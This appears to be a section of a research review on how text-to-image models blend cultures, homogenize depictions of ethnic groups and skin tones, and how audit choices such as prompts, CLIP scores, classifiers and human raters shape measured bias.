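In *When Cultures Meet*, Bhalerao, Ignat and colleagues (2025) systematically tested combinations of cultures with MosAIG, a benchmark in which a model draws a person from one country at a landmark in another. They paired people from Germany, India, Spain, the United States and Vietnam with 25 landmarks, and varied the person's age and gender and the language of the prompt. The 9,000 pictures came from a smaller version of FLUX.1 and from AltDiffusion, an open model that accepts prompts in 18 languages.

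The researchers compared two ways of writing the prompt. A simple one reads "A Vietnamese girl wearing traditional attire, standing in front of the Golden Gate Bridge." For the detailed version, five language-model agents share the work:

1. A moderator passes on the facts about the person and the landmark.
2. Three agents describe the person's country, the person's age and gender, and the landmark. They question each other for two rounds, for example about whether an outfit suits a young girl.
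3. A summarizer condenses the descriptions to at most 77 tokens, or word pieces.

The resulting prompt names the áo dài, a long Vietnamese tunic, and mentions the bridge's orange-red towers.

Two annotators checked 300 of the pictures. With simple prompts, FLUX omitted the landmark in 15 of 75 pictures and got the person wrong in 10, particularly the clothing and facial features. With detailed prompts, it got the landmark wrong in 2 of 75 pictures and the person wrong in 5, but the background was still inaccurate in 38.

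Bhalerao and colleagues expected better results when the person and the landmark came from the same country, but they found no consistent pattern. With detailed prompts, the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt at American landmarks was 0.34 for Indian and Vietnamese people and 0.33 for Americans. The lowest score, 0.28, was for Vietnamese people at Spanish landmarks. These scores are a weak test of blending, because a picture can score highly on CLIP when it contains the right elements in the wrong arrangement.

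The detailed prompts may have worked better only because they contained more information. Bhalerao and colleagues suggest comparing them with prompts expanded by a single model, to test whether the conversation between agents helps. The agents also introduced their own defaults. For Germans, they specified a dirndl or lederhosen, the dress of Bavaria and the Alps. One prompt described a Vietnamese girl's hair as "tied back with a nón lá hat", but a nón lá is a conical hat and can't tie hair back.

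### The language of the prompt

The language of a prompt can act as a second identity, even if the user means to name only one. *SoS*, short for "surface over semantics", tests what happens when the two conflict, as when a Finnish sentence asks for a Nigerian woman. Native speakers translated prompts about 171 cultural groups from English into 13 other languages, and seven open models generated the pictures. For a picture with embedding e, made from a prompt in language l about culture c, the score is:

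SoS = cos(m_c, e) − cos(s_l, e)

Here m_c is the average embedding of all pictures about that culture, whatever the prompt language, and s_l is the average embedding of all pictures from prompts in that language, whatever the culture. A negative score means that the picture resembles others made from prompts in the same language more than others of the culture it should show.

The average was negative for six of the seven models, ranging from −0.048 for SDXL to −0.007 for Kandinsky 3. AltDiffusion averaged 0.05, but it too tended to follow the language for prompts in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its training had not explicitly covered. All the other models showed a "strong" pull of language in at least two languages, where "strong" means in the lowest quarter of all model-language combinations. Some combinations must always fall in that quarter, so the label alone does not show that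 the pull was large.

The score reflects differences that people can see. Three annotators with German, Indian and Chinese backgrounds chose the best of five cultural labels for each of 450 pictures, and their majority choice agreed with the score 74% of the time. MosAIG adds a little more support, since pictures from Hindi prompts matched the prompt slightly better when it described an Indian person (0.17) than a Spanish or American one (0.13).

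The language of a prompt can be a reasonable clue to which culture to depict when the prompt doesn't specify one. *SoS* gives the example of "house of the president", which could reasonably depend on the language, whereas a medieval knight should not. If the user has named a nationality, the language is no longer needed as a clue.

### Mixed heritage and shared customs

An image that mixes features of different groups can be accurate. Many people have parents from different groups, and neighbouring cultures share clothes, food and styles of building. Women in both India and Bangladesh wear saris, so the Bangladeshi participants in the South Asian study objected to the patterns and styling, not to the garment. Mughal architecture drew on Persian and Central Asian models, so some resemblance to buildings further west is accurate, but the participants complained that Mughal cityscapes looked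 clearly Ottoman, Middle Eastern or even East Asian.

Kazakhstan is home to Kazakhs, Russians and Uzbeks, so an accurate set of pictures of its people would include all three groups, with different people in different clothes. A single outfit that combines Kazakh, Uzbek and Russian elements is a stereotyped composite unless people actually wear that combination.

A rule against all mixtures would encourage stereotypes, because the easiest way to make a picture unmistakably Vietnamese is to put everyone in national costume. MosAIG partly rewards this, since its prompts ask for traditional attire, though most Vietnamese visitors to the Golden Gate Bridge presumably wear ordinary clothes. A better test is whether the combination exists in real life and whether the prompt calls for it. If a user asks for a woman with a Nigerian father and a Korean mother, a picture that reflects only one side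 of her family may be wrong.

Repeatedly mistaking a smaller culture for its larger neighbour does more harm than occasional confusion in both directions, because it makes the smaller culture harder to see. One Bangladeshi participant in the South Asian study recalled that other people had always taken them for an Indian.

### Sparse data and coarse captions

A common explanation is that models have learned from too few well-labelled pictures of smaller groups. Aylin Caliskan told the University of Washington that data about underrepresented groups is scarcer and tends to be stereotypical. McMullan and Stasiuk point to the captions. Australia has more than 250 Indigenous languages, each specific to a people and a place, but a training picture's caption may not identify the group a headdress or painting comes from.

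Several findings fit this explanation. Participants in the study by Qadri and colleagues found pictures of famous northern Indian buildings, such as the Red Fort, more accurate than those of Bangladesh's national mosque. *CuRe* (2025) tests cultural items that rarely appear in pictures. Its prompt for a Hardangerbunad, a Norwegian regional costume, returned a landscape of mountains and fjords with no costume. The model had apparently linked the word to Norway without learning that it names a costume. In MosAIG, performance in the five languages had a correlation of 0.5 with the estimated amount of web data in each, though five data points are too few to rule out chance.

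The link to training data is still an inference. Researchers could test it directly by counting the relevant training pictures, or by retraining a model with more specific captions and checking whether the errors change.

Coarse captions alone don't explain why a model mixes features of different groups in one figure. Suppose every training picture of Kazakh, Kyrgyz or Uzbek dress had the caption "Central Asian costume". A model that had learned these pictures perfectly would draw a Kazakh outfit one time and an Uzbek outfit the next. A model that combines the outfits must also have failed to learn which hat goes with which coat. Too few examples could cause that failure, but this part of the explanation is conjecture.

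### Text embeddings that lie close together

The text encoder may also contribute to blending. If it gives "Kazakh" and "Uzbek" almost the same embedding, the image network receives nearly the same input for both and has little basis for drawing them differently. Captions that often mention the two peoples together could bring their embeddings closer, so this may be one way coarse captions cause blending.

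*SoS* offers indirect evidence that the encoder matters. An encoder processes a prompt in a series of layers, and the image network normally uses the output of a late one. The researchers instead generated images from every fourth layer of the encoders in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3. The influence of the prompt's language was mostly slight in early layers and grew in later ones, although for European languages in Kandinsky 3 it weakened again from layer 20 onwards.

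However, early layers often produce images close to abstract noise, so a score near zero may only mean that the picture shows no recognisable culture. The experiment also concerns languages, so it provides little evidence about whether a model confuses neighbouring groups in an English prompt. Researchers could test this by measuring the cosine similarity between group labels and checking whether models most often confuse the closest pairs.

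Commercial systems can add default details to a prompt before it reaches the encoder. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* found that models repeatedly added words such as "alps", "chalet" and "fondue" when they rewrote prompts about Switzerland.

### Traits attached to the wrong person

In Meta's images of couples, the model may have failed to attach the words "Asian" and "white" to the right people. Through cross-attention, the word "Asian" can affect the part of the picture that shows the wife as well as the part that shows the husband. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026), in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, call this semantic leakage. Rare data and similar embeddings are less convincing explanations here, since both words are common and appear with very many pictures.

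Their experiment shows what happens when each person receives a separate instruction. They asked FLUX.1-Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large for groups of two to four people in various occupations, without naming an ethnicity. After the first few steps, a small added network located the outline of each person from the generator's own attention patterns. The program then assigned each person a race and gender at random and changed the picture only inside that person's outline:

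v = v₀ + λ Σ Mᵢ (vᵢ − v₀)

Here v₀ is the change the generator would normally make at this step, and vᵢ is the change it would make if the prompt described the group assigned to person i. Mᵢ is 1 inside that person's outline and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength.

To measure variety within a picture, software sorted the n faces into eight groups, made up of four races and two genders. If p is the share of faces in a group, then:

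H = −Σ p log p / log min(n, 8)

H is 0 when everyone belongs to the same group and 1 when the picture is as varied as the number of faces allows.

| Instruction | FLUX.1-Dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| One group for the whole picture | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| A separate group for each person | 0.79 | 0.83 |

Both models can therefore draw people of different groups side by side when each instruction applies only to its own region of the picture, while an instruction for the whole picture makes people more alike. This makes leakage a plausible cause of the failures with couples, but these results don't test it directly because the prompts named no ethnicities that the models could have confused.

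Patterns in the training data could also explain the couples in Meta's images. If most pictures of married Asian men show them with Asian wives, the model may default to that pairing, just as Midjourney may have defaulted to a familiar pairing when asked for Black African doctors treating white children. Leakage alone should affect an Asian woman with a white husband about as often as an Asian man with a white wife, whereas training data could make one of these couples easier to generate than the other. Sato's only accurate picture showed an Asian woman with a white husband, but one success is too little evidence to choose between the explanations.

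## Loss of variety among images of the same group

In the experiment on group pictures, an even mix of four races and two genders counts as full variety. A model could reach that score while giving every Asian woman it draws the same face, because the score depends only on how many people from each group appear. The number of training images is also an unreliable measure of variety. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) compares the number of training images from each country with how varied those images are, and countries with more images did not always have more varied ones.

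### Average similarity between images

To measure variety within a group, researchers usually compare every image with every other image of that group. If eᵢ is the embedding of image i and the set has n images, the average similarity of image i to the rest is:

hᵢ = Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) / (n − 1), summed over every j except i

The homogenization score of the set is the mean of these averages:

h = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

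Suppose a set has three images, A, B and C. The similarity is 0.8 between A and B, 0.7 between A and C, and 0.6 between B and C. The average similarity to the other two images is then 0.75 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.65 for C. The set's score is the mean of these averages, 0.70. A higher score means less variety.

AlDahoul and colleagues applied this measure to 1,000 SDXL images per race, which gives 499,500 pairs per group. White faces were the most varied. Middle Eastern faces were the least varied, with a mean similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for Latinx faces. These averages combine men and women, so a group that SDXL depicts mostly as one gender would have a higher mean similarity for that reason alone.

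### Whether the encoder creates the similarity

The embeddings in this test come from the researchers' own race classifier. A network trained to sort faces by race would place faces of the same race close together, so every group would look homogenized even if its faces varied.

The design of the classifier removes most of this doubt. The embedding comes from VGGFace, a network trained on millions of celebrity photographs to recognise individuals. VGGFace therefore had to learn to tell people apart, including people of the same race. A separate program predicts race from the embedding. Only this second program learned from race labels, and it doesn't change the embedding.

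However, face-recognition networks don't do this equally well for every group. In *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019), every system tested gave higher similarity scores to photographs of two different African-American people than to photographs of two different white people. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports higher scores for pairs of women than for pairs of men among white, African-American and Asian people. These differences also affect scores for generated faces, as *NAMESAKES* (2026) acknowledges of its own measurements.

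A fair test therefore needs real photographs of the same group, scored with the same encoder:

excess similarity = h(generated) − h(real)

SDXL's score of 0.61 for Middle Eastern people would show almost no loss of variety if real photographs scored 0.60, but a severe loss if they scored 0.30. AlDahoul and colleagues don't report scores for real photographs, although they had thousands of real faces with race labels in the dataset they used to train the classifier.

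The same encoder gave a mean of only 0.41 to Middle Eastern faces from SDXL-Div, a version of SDXL that they retrained on real photographs. The encoder can therefore tell varied Middle Eastern faces apart, so a good part of the 0.61 must come from SDXL's pictures. The ranking of the groups is less certain, because the encoder may still overstate the similarity of faces in some groups more than in others.

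*SIG* (2024) compares generated faces with real ones, race by race, using two face-recognition models. One of them, ArcFace, scored the generated people as slightly more alike than the real ones overall, but for Asian faces the two sets of scores largely overlapped. *SIG* was designed to create distinct people for testing face recognition, so its results provide little evidence about ordinary prompts, but the same procedure would work for the missing comparison on SDXL.

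Face recognition scores also differ from the resemblance people see. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) concludes that the scores rise with facial similarity but may depend mainly on other things. A good recognition network has to identify a man with or without his beard, at 30 or 50, so it learns to give beards and signs of age little weight. If SDXL gave every man a beard, a face encoder might therefore understate how alike the men look to a viewer.

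### Skin tones in three versions of Stable Diffusion

Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025), in *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, measured skin colour instead of using face embeddings. They used a list of 93 stigmatized identities, meaning traits that lower a person's standing in some social setting. The list includes illnesses, disabilities, religions and seven ethnic identities, among them Black, Latino, Middle Eastern and South Asian. For each identity, they generated 50 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL. Every prompt specified a front-facing photo with a neutral background in daylight, to reduce differences in lighting.

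They measured the skin tone of each image in four steps:

1. A network marks the skin in the picture. The researchers dropped images in which skin covered less than 10% of the area.
2. The program converts the colours to CIELAB, a system in which equal distances correspond roughly to equal differences for the human eye.
3. It computes the lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and the hue angle, from 0° for red to 90° for yellow.
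4. It groups similar skin colours together and averages the three largest clusters, which gives one tone per image.

Skin tones in the XL version were 13.53% darker than in version 1.5, with mean lightness falling from 66.49 to 57.49. They were also 23.76% less red, as the hue angle rose from 41.71° to 51.62°. The hue percentage depends on where the colour circle starts, so the change of about 10° is easier to interpret.

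A darker average moves away from the light-skinned default of earlier versions and is not in itself a loss of variety. But the change between versions 2.1 and XL was uneven. Mean lightness fell by only two points across all the identities, while for Black people it fell from 45.88 to 32.68.

Wilson and colleagues measured variety by calculating how far each image's tone lay from the average for its prompt. They used ΔE, a measure of colour difference that is 0 for identical colours and 100 for opposites such as black and white. On faces, people can barely see a difference below 5.

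| Mean ΔE | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven ethnic identities | 7.18 | 7.92 | 5.04 |
| All stigmatized identities | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |
| Neutral prompt | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |

Skin tones for ethnic identities varied about 30% less in Stable Diffusion XL than in version 1.5, and the remaining differences were hard to see. Wilson and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion makes skin tones more uniform for ethnic identities than for other people. That fits the two earlier versions but not XL, where skin tones varied slightly more for the ethnic prompts than for the neutral prompt. Skin tones for the neutral prompt varied 40% less in XL than in version 1.5, so most of the narrowing in XL did not come from naming a group.

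Wilson and colleagues compared their results with real photographs. The standard deviation of lightness, a measure of spread, was 8.16 for XL and between 10.06 and 12.00 for three collections of real faces. The two older versions were within the real range, at about 11. XL's range of hues was about half that of two collections but 36% wider than that of the third, the Chicago Face Database. Wilson and colleagues suggest that this collection varies little because it has only 739 faces, but a small sample doesn't usually shrink the spread, and uniform studio lighting is a more likely reason.

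This comparison pools all the identities because the real collections don't record most of them. It shows that XL's skin tones overall varied too little in lightness, but not whether the Latino people in its images, for example, varied less than real Latino people do.

### Similarity within and between groups

Mucher and colleagues measured variety in Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. Their prompts named a job, a place or a surname, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the finished pictures by perceived race. They then calculated a homogeneity gap:

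gap = average similarity within the group − average similarity to other groups

The subtraction removes similarities shared by all the pictures, such as the plain background and ID-photo style that every prompt requested. Pictures classified as Black were the most alike in all three models. For faces alone, their gap in Flux Schnell was 0.110. White faces were the most varied in SDXL but not in Stable Diffusion 3.5, where their gap was 0.107, compared with 0.065 for Asian faces.

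Mucher and colleagues compared images using both CLIP embeddings and face embeddings. For Asian people in Imagen 4 Fast, the gap was 0.106 with CLIP and 0.083 with the face encoder, so the pictures resembled each other more in style or composition than in the faces. Surnames could have much the same effect as group labels. Imagen 4 Fast's gap was 0.239 for "Nguyen" and 0.237 for "Kim".

Stable Diffusion 3.5's images had a wide range of skin tones but were the most alike, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.614, compared with 0.592 for Imagen 4 Fast and 0.500 for Flux Schnell. Measuring only skin tone would have missed much of this similarity.

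Interpreting the gap still requires a comparison with real photographs, because a face encoder that places photos of real Black people closer together than photos of real white people can produce a larger gap for Black faces even when the generator treats both groups alike. Sorting pictures by perceived race may also leave out members of a group who don't look typical, which would make the group seem more uniform than it is.

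A group's gap is lower when its faces closely resemble those of other groups. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* that the embeddings of Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces overlap more than those of White, Black and Asian faces. Their 19 human raters also often confused the first three groups. Middle Eastern faces could therefore be very alike and still have a modest gap.

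Lighting may affect the results for dark skin too. In Imagen 4 Fast, faces with a lightness below 40 had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for those between 40 and 55, though the darkest group had only 40 images. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) reports that two badly underexposed photographs of different people score as more alike than two well-exposed ones, so some of the difference could come from dark pictures rather than similar faces.

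### Models that repeat themselves for any prompt

Mucher and colleagues chose fast, cheap versions of the three model families. Many fast versions are distilled, meaning developers train them to imitate a slower model in only a few steps. According to *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026), such models can return very similar pictures for one prompt even when the starting noise changes. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) show this for Flux Schnell and SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL. When they chose the starting noise deliberately instead of at random, the pictures became varied again, so the models could produce more variety than they usually did.

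If a model produces similar images for any given prompt, its images of a Kazakh woman will also look alike. To show that the group label causes the similarity, researchers need to compare these images with the same model's images for other prompts, as Wilson and colleagues did with their neutral prompt.

### Clusters and near-copies

An average can hide how the images in a set are arranged. Two other measures help with this. The Vendi Score arranges all the pairwise similarities in a table, divides it by the number of images and finds its eigenvalues λ, which show how the variety is spread over independent directions:

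Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The result can be read as the effective number of different images. The other measure is the average similarity between each image and its closest match in the set. The table shows all three measures for invented sets of 1,000 images, in which unrelated faces have a similarity of 0 and copies have a similarity of 1.

| Set of 1,000 images | Mean similarity | Vendi Score | Mean similarity to closest match |
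|---|---|---|---|
| 500 copies each of two unrelated faces | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 faces, every pair at 0.5 | 0.50 | 63 | 0.50 |
| Two copies each of 500 unrelated faces | 0.00 | 500 | 1.00 |

Mean similarity doesn't distinguish the first set, which has only two faces, from the second, in which every face is different. The closest match reveals copies but gives the same result for two faces as for 500. The Vendi Score separates all three sets, but it also depends on the encoder, as *CuRe* points out.

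*SynthFaces* (2026) filtered generated faces by their closest matches for a dataset meant to have balanced groups. Filtering lowered the closest-match score from 0.355 to 0.295, slightly below the 0.305 of the real training faces. The paper calls these scores distances, but they appear to be similarities, because the filter was meant to increase variety. The filter removed many faces from the groups that the generator drew with little variety, which made the groups less balanced.

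### Counting visible features

None of these scores shows which features are missing. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) reports that people judge variety more accurately when they are told which feature to compare. Raters chose the more varied of two sets of four pictures of everyday things. They were right 30% of the time when the question named no feature, and 82.5% of the time when it named one, such as the material of a chair. The Vendi Score agreed with human judgments about 65% of the time.

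Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, therefore counted features directly. They generated 160,000 pictures of ten subjects, such as houses, cars and dogs, in 16 countries. A vision-language model answered questions about each picture, such as what the walls of a house were made of. If p is the share of pictures with a given answer and k is the number of possible answers, the variety for that question is:

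variety = (exp(−Σ p ln p) − 1) / (k − 1)

The score is 1 when all answers are equally common and 0 when every picture has the same answer. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures, 99% of Egyptian houses were made of stone, which would give a score of about 0.02 if there were four possible materials.

Basu and colleagues applied the same questions to real photographs that people in many countries had taken for a research collection. The appearance of the subjects scored 0.60 in the real photographs and 0.44 in the generated images, and backgrounds scored 0.42 and 0.31 respectively. The SDXL face study lacks such a comparison with real photographs, though the comparison by Basu and colleagues covers objects and animals instead of people. Their method can also miss any feature that its questions don't cover.

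Pictures for wealthier countries were not more varied. Across all the scores in *GeoDiv*, pictures for the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan were among the least varied, along with those for India, while pictures for Egypt and Colombia were among the most varied. Low variety in pictures of objects therefore doesn't follow the divide between the Global South and the West that appeared in clothing.

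Newer models did not consistently produce more or less varied images. In *GeoDiv*, the score for variety in the subjects' appearance fell from 0.51 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.45 in version 3 and 0.40 in version 3.5. But Albuquerque and colleagues found that Google's Imagen 3 produced more varied images than Imagen 2.5.

Wei and colleagues estimated the ages of faces generated by eight models released between 2023 and 2025, from prompts that named no group. In six of the models, more than 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39 years old, though only about 30% of the world's population is in that age range. Such a set of faces could have an even mix of races and a wide range of skin tones and still include almost no children or old people.

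## How prompts, raters and classifiers change the measured result

Wei and colleagues' finding on age depends on their prompts and on how they estimated ages, and other audits' results depend on similar choices. Alsudais, for example, would have reported a rate of traditional clothing almost four times as high using only cooking scenes as using only laptop scenes.

### Adding a context to the prompt

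Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, varied the context systematically, although they studied 92 occupations and not ethnic groups. Some of their prompts named only the occupation, as in "a photo of a doctor". Others added a place and an activity, which either suited the occupation or had nothing to do with it. FLUX.1, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image generated 66,240 pictures from these prompts, and GPT-5-mini labelled features such as gender, clothing and camera angle. For each feature, the researchers calculated a bias intensity:

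BI = 1 − (−Σ p ln p) / ln k

Here p is the share of pictures with a given label, and k is the number of possible labels. The result is 0 when all labels are equally common and 1 when every picture has the same label.

The same experiment shows more bias in unrelated contexts, or slightly less, depending on how the researchers calculated the average. The average intensity rose from 0.452 without a context to 0.499 in unrelated contexts when they pooled the pictures of all occupations, but fell from 0.724 to 0.694 when they calculated it for each occupation first and then averaged the results.

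An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three kinds of clothing, and without a context every chef wears a white jacket and every farmer wears overalls. In a park, 80% of each group wear T-shirts and the rest keep their work clothes. Clothing within each occupation becomes more varied, so the average of the separate scores falls from 1 to 0.54. But chefs and farmers now look more alike, so the pooled score rises from 0.37 to 0.42.

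Researchers need to score each group separately to find out whether a group label triggers a stereotype. If a model drew every Mexican in a sombrero and every Iranian in a turban, the headgear would still look fairly varied when the groups were pooled.

Some features hardly changed with the context. Nurses were women in 99% of each model's pictures, and the share stayed within a few points whatever the setting. Kolli and colleagues also report that 93.3% of the links between an occupation and a label were stable when they varied the wording or details of the prompt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they counted a link as stable if a statistical test found no significant change. The average label appeared in only about 1% of the pictures, and such a test rarely detects changes in something so uncommon. Wording also matters for claims that a model amplifies bias, because a prompt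 may not match the training captions used for the baseline.

### CLIP as judge and as part of the generator

Sorting thousands of pictures by hand is slow, so many researchers use CLIP instead. Jha and colleagues used it to measure stereotypical pull, and Dehdashtian and colleagues used it to detect turbans and beards. But the generators in both studies also use CLIP text encoders to process the prompt, so a flaw in CLIP can affect both the picture and its score.

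If CLIP places the word "Iranian" close to pictures of men in turbans, the text encoder may push the generator towards turbans. CLIP would also score a man in a turban as a better match for "Iranian" than a bareheaded man. The risk of rewarding the stereotype is smaller when CLIP only detects a visible object, as in the turban counts.

Rambhatla and Misra (2023), in *SelfEval*, show that the ranking of two generators can depend on which CLIP model judges them. The generators used text encoders from different CLIP models. On all three sets of prompts, each generator beat the other when the judge was the CLIP model that supplied its encoder. Rambhatla and Misra suspect that the pictures keep traces of the encoder. Their test measured how well pictures matched prompts in general, so the size of the effect for ethnic groups is unknown.

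CLIP is also poor at matching attributes to objects. It chose the right caption 55.4% of the time in a test where guessing would score 50%. It would therefore probably be unreliable at telling an Asian man with a white wife from a white man with an Asian wife, which an audit of mixed couples must do to detect swapped ethnicities.

*CLIPScore* (2021) proposes the usual score for how well a picture matches a text, and warns that such scores reflect biases in the training data. *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023) compares CLIP with human raters. For pictures generated without a country name, CLIP scored Stable Diffusion above DALL·E 2, but the raters saw no significant difference in how well the pictures represented their countries.

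Rambhatla and Misra propose a test that needs no outside rater or classifier. They give the generator a real photograph and several captions, and calculate which caption makes the photograph most likely. The results agreed with human comparisons of four models. However, the test measures how well a generator matches captions to photographs, so it can't show how often turbans, for example, appear in the pictures the generator makes.

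### Assigning a race to a generated face

A generated face has no ancestry or identity to check a label against, so the only standard is how viewers see it. Wei and colleagues found that viewers often disagree. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed categories don't capture the full range of human identity. Fixed categories can also hide blending, because a classifier limited to the labels Asian and White will count a face with features of both as an ordinary member of one group.

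Even a fairly accurate classifier can badly distort a small share. Let p be the share of faces that viewers would call Middle Eastern. The classifier recognises a share s of these faces and wrongly gives the same label to a share f of all the others. Then:

measured share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 5% of generated faces depict a certain group, and a classifier correctly labels 80% of them but also assigns 10% of the other faces to that group. The measured share is then 4% + 9.5% = 13.5%, almost three times the true share. Researchers who know both error rates can calculate the true share from the measured one. But they usually know the rates only for real photographs, and the rates may differ for generated faces. For example, a beard and a robe in every picture could make Middle Eastern men easier to recognise.

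### Vision-language models as judges of mixed cultures

A vision-language model can answer open questions, such as which country an outfit comes from, so it seems better suited to detecting blending. In *World in a Frame*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on pictures of food. They made about 23,000 pictures using 247 dishes from 30 countries. Some showed a dish alone on a white background, while others added a second dish, a street or landmark, or both. The models had to name the dish and the country most closely associated with it.

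Even when a dish appeared alone, the models often labelled African and Asian food as Indian or Chinese. Accuracy at identifying the country fell by 14 percentage points when the researchers added a background from a particular culture. Across the mixed pictures, about 15% of answers switched to the country of the added dish or background, and another 12% to a different country on the same continent. Adding an apple, a car, scissors or a teddy bear generally did no more harm than adding something from another culture, and often less, so clutter alone doesn't explain the errors.

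A judge with these weaknesses could miss the blending it is meant to detect. For example, if a generator draws a woman in an Indian outfit in front of Bangladesh's national mosque, a judge that relies on the background may label the outfit Bangladeshi and miss the error. The judge could also label a correct Bangladeshi outfit Indian, because India is its default for the region. The experiment covered only food, so error rates for clothes and faces may differ, and newer models may do better.

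Kim and colleagues tried to correct the problem in two small open models. Telling the models to focus on the dish helped slightly in most cases. Further training on mixed pictures helped more, but accuracy started very low. For single dishes with a background, the accuracy of one model, Ovis2.5, rose from 5.7% to 8.6%.

*What makes a good metric?* (2024) warns that models that answer questions about pictures can favour "yes" and the first answer in a list. An audit that asks "Is this man wearing a turban?" may therefore overcount turbans. Researchers can check for these biases by also asking whether the man's head is bare and by shuffling the order of the answers.

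### Flat scores and falling human ratings

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compares automatic scores with human ratings of pictures that models edited five times in a row. For every edit, the model was told to make the picture represent a given subject in China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria or the United States. People with inside knowledge of that country rated the original and the versions after one, three and five edits. Their ratings fell sharply, while the CLIP score for the match between picture and prompt stayed flat or rose slightly.

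The editing models often added flags or changed the colours instead of correcting details of clothing and architecture. These changes may bring a picture closer to the country's name in CLIP's embedding space without making it more accurate. However, the human score averaged ratings for image quality and cultural representation, so part of its decline may come from visual damage caused by repeated editing.

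The study also tests a score designed for culture. To compute it, a program retrieves Wikipedia text about the subject, a language model turns the text into yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answers them for each picture. The score agreed with the raters on the best picture 73.8% of the time and on the worst picture 83.7% of the time. The 25% expected from guessing among four pictures is too low a baseline. If raters usually preferred the original and disliked the fifth edit, ranking the pictures by fewest edits would also agree with them often.

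### Who is a competent rater

Raters from a country don't necessarily know enough to judge a picture of it. In the community evaluation by Kiden and colleagues, only one of the three Swiss raters spotted the Bavarian costume. The group's Krippendorff's alpha for coherence was −0.26, on a scale where 1 means full agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. A researcher who treated low agreement as a sign of careless rating might have discarded the rater who correctly identified the costume.

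The same Swiss group agreed unanimously that every picture was stereotyped and none was demeaning. They said the stereotypes matched an idealised image that Switzerland promotes, partly to attract tourists. Ugandan raters found 60% of their pictures demeaning. Those pictures showed mostly rural poverty, even for the capital.

Other disagreements had no factual answer. The only woman in the Nigerian group, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found a picture of a person demeaning, while two men were satisfied with it. In the South Korean group, the youngest member objected to a face with double eyelids, a feature linked to pressure about appearance, but two raters aged 57 did not. With so few raters, Kiden and colleagues can't separate the effects of age, gender and residence from personal opinion.

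Which annotators are qualified to judge an image depends on the question. Almost anyone can see whether a man is wearing a turban, so Jha and colleagues could show annotators pictures without telling them the nationality. Distinguishing Swiss from Bavarian dress takes regional knowledge, which a costume historian from another country may have even if a Swiss citizen does not. Nigerians, including those who live abroad, are the right people to judge whether a picture demeans Nigerians, and they may reasonably disagree with one another.

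Researchers can settle a dispute about lederhosen by consulting a reliable source. When raters disagree about whether a picture is demeaning, it is more useful to report how many held each view and who they were. The three coherence ratings of the Bavarian costume average 3.3 out of 5, but that average doesn't show the error or why the raters disagreed.

### What an averaged portrait hides

In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) condense a large set of pictures into a single face that the public can understand at a glance. They used SDXL to generate pictures for 40 prompts, such as "a doctor" and "a felon". Their program discards pictures in which it finds no face or the head is turned or tilted too far. It then rotates, scales and shifts the rest so that the eyes line up. Finally, it sets each pixel of the combined face to the median, or middle value, of that pixel across the aligned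 pictures.

The portraits for criminal and marginalized identities had darker skin than the others, and those for white-collar jobs had lighter skin. An emotion classifier also gave darker portraits higher anger scores. The classifier could be biased, but a prompt word such as "prisoner" may also produce both a darker face and a grimmer expression. This could happen even if the model doesn't associate dark skin with anger for any given prompt.

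In the user study for *GLEaN*, 291 American adults saw either the portraits or a table of gender shares and average skin tones. Both groups noticed the biases. Participants spent an average of 56.3 seconds on the portraits and 82.7 seconds on the table, but their self-reported understanding did not differ significantly. The table also had a problem, because the researchers sorted the pictures by gender using CLIP, which SDXL also uses to process its prompts.

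Republicans who saw the portraits were more concerned about the biases than Republicans who saw the table. But this was one of two significant results in 114 tests of subgroup differences. At the study's 1% threshold, chance alone would produce about one.

The portraits don't show variety well because a median reflects the majority. Suppose a cheek pixel has a brightness of 200 in 60 pictures and 80 in the other 40. The median is 200, the same as if all 100 people had light skin. Only six of the 40 portraits looked female, but that doesn't mean 15% of the people in the pictures were women, because a prompt that produced 40% women would probably still give a male portrait.

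Ding and colleagues acknowledge that very different sets of pictures can produce similar portraits. A portrait therefore can't be used to measure homogenization. It is also a poor guide to blending, because the program calculates each pixel separately. A portrait made from pictures of several groups may combine features that never appeared together in one picture.

### Auditing more than 100 models

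*Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) examined 103 open models released between August 2022 and December 2024. On its combined score, general-purpose models became less biased over time, while models adapted for art and animation became more biased. There were exceptions, such as SDXL, which scored worse than the older Stable Diffusion 1.4.

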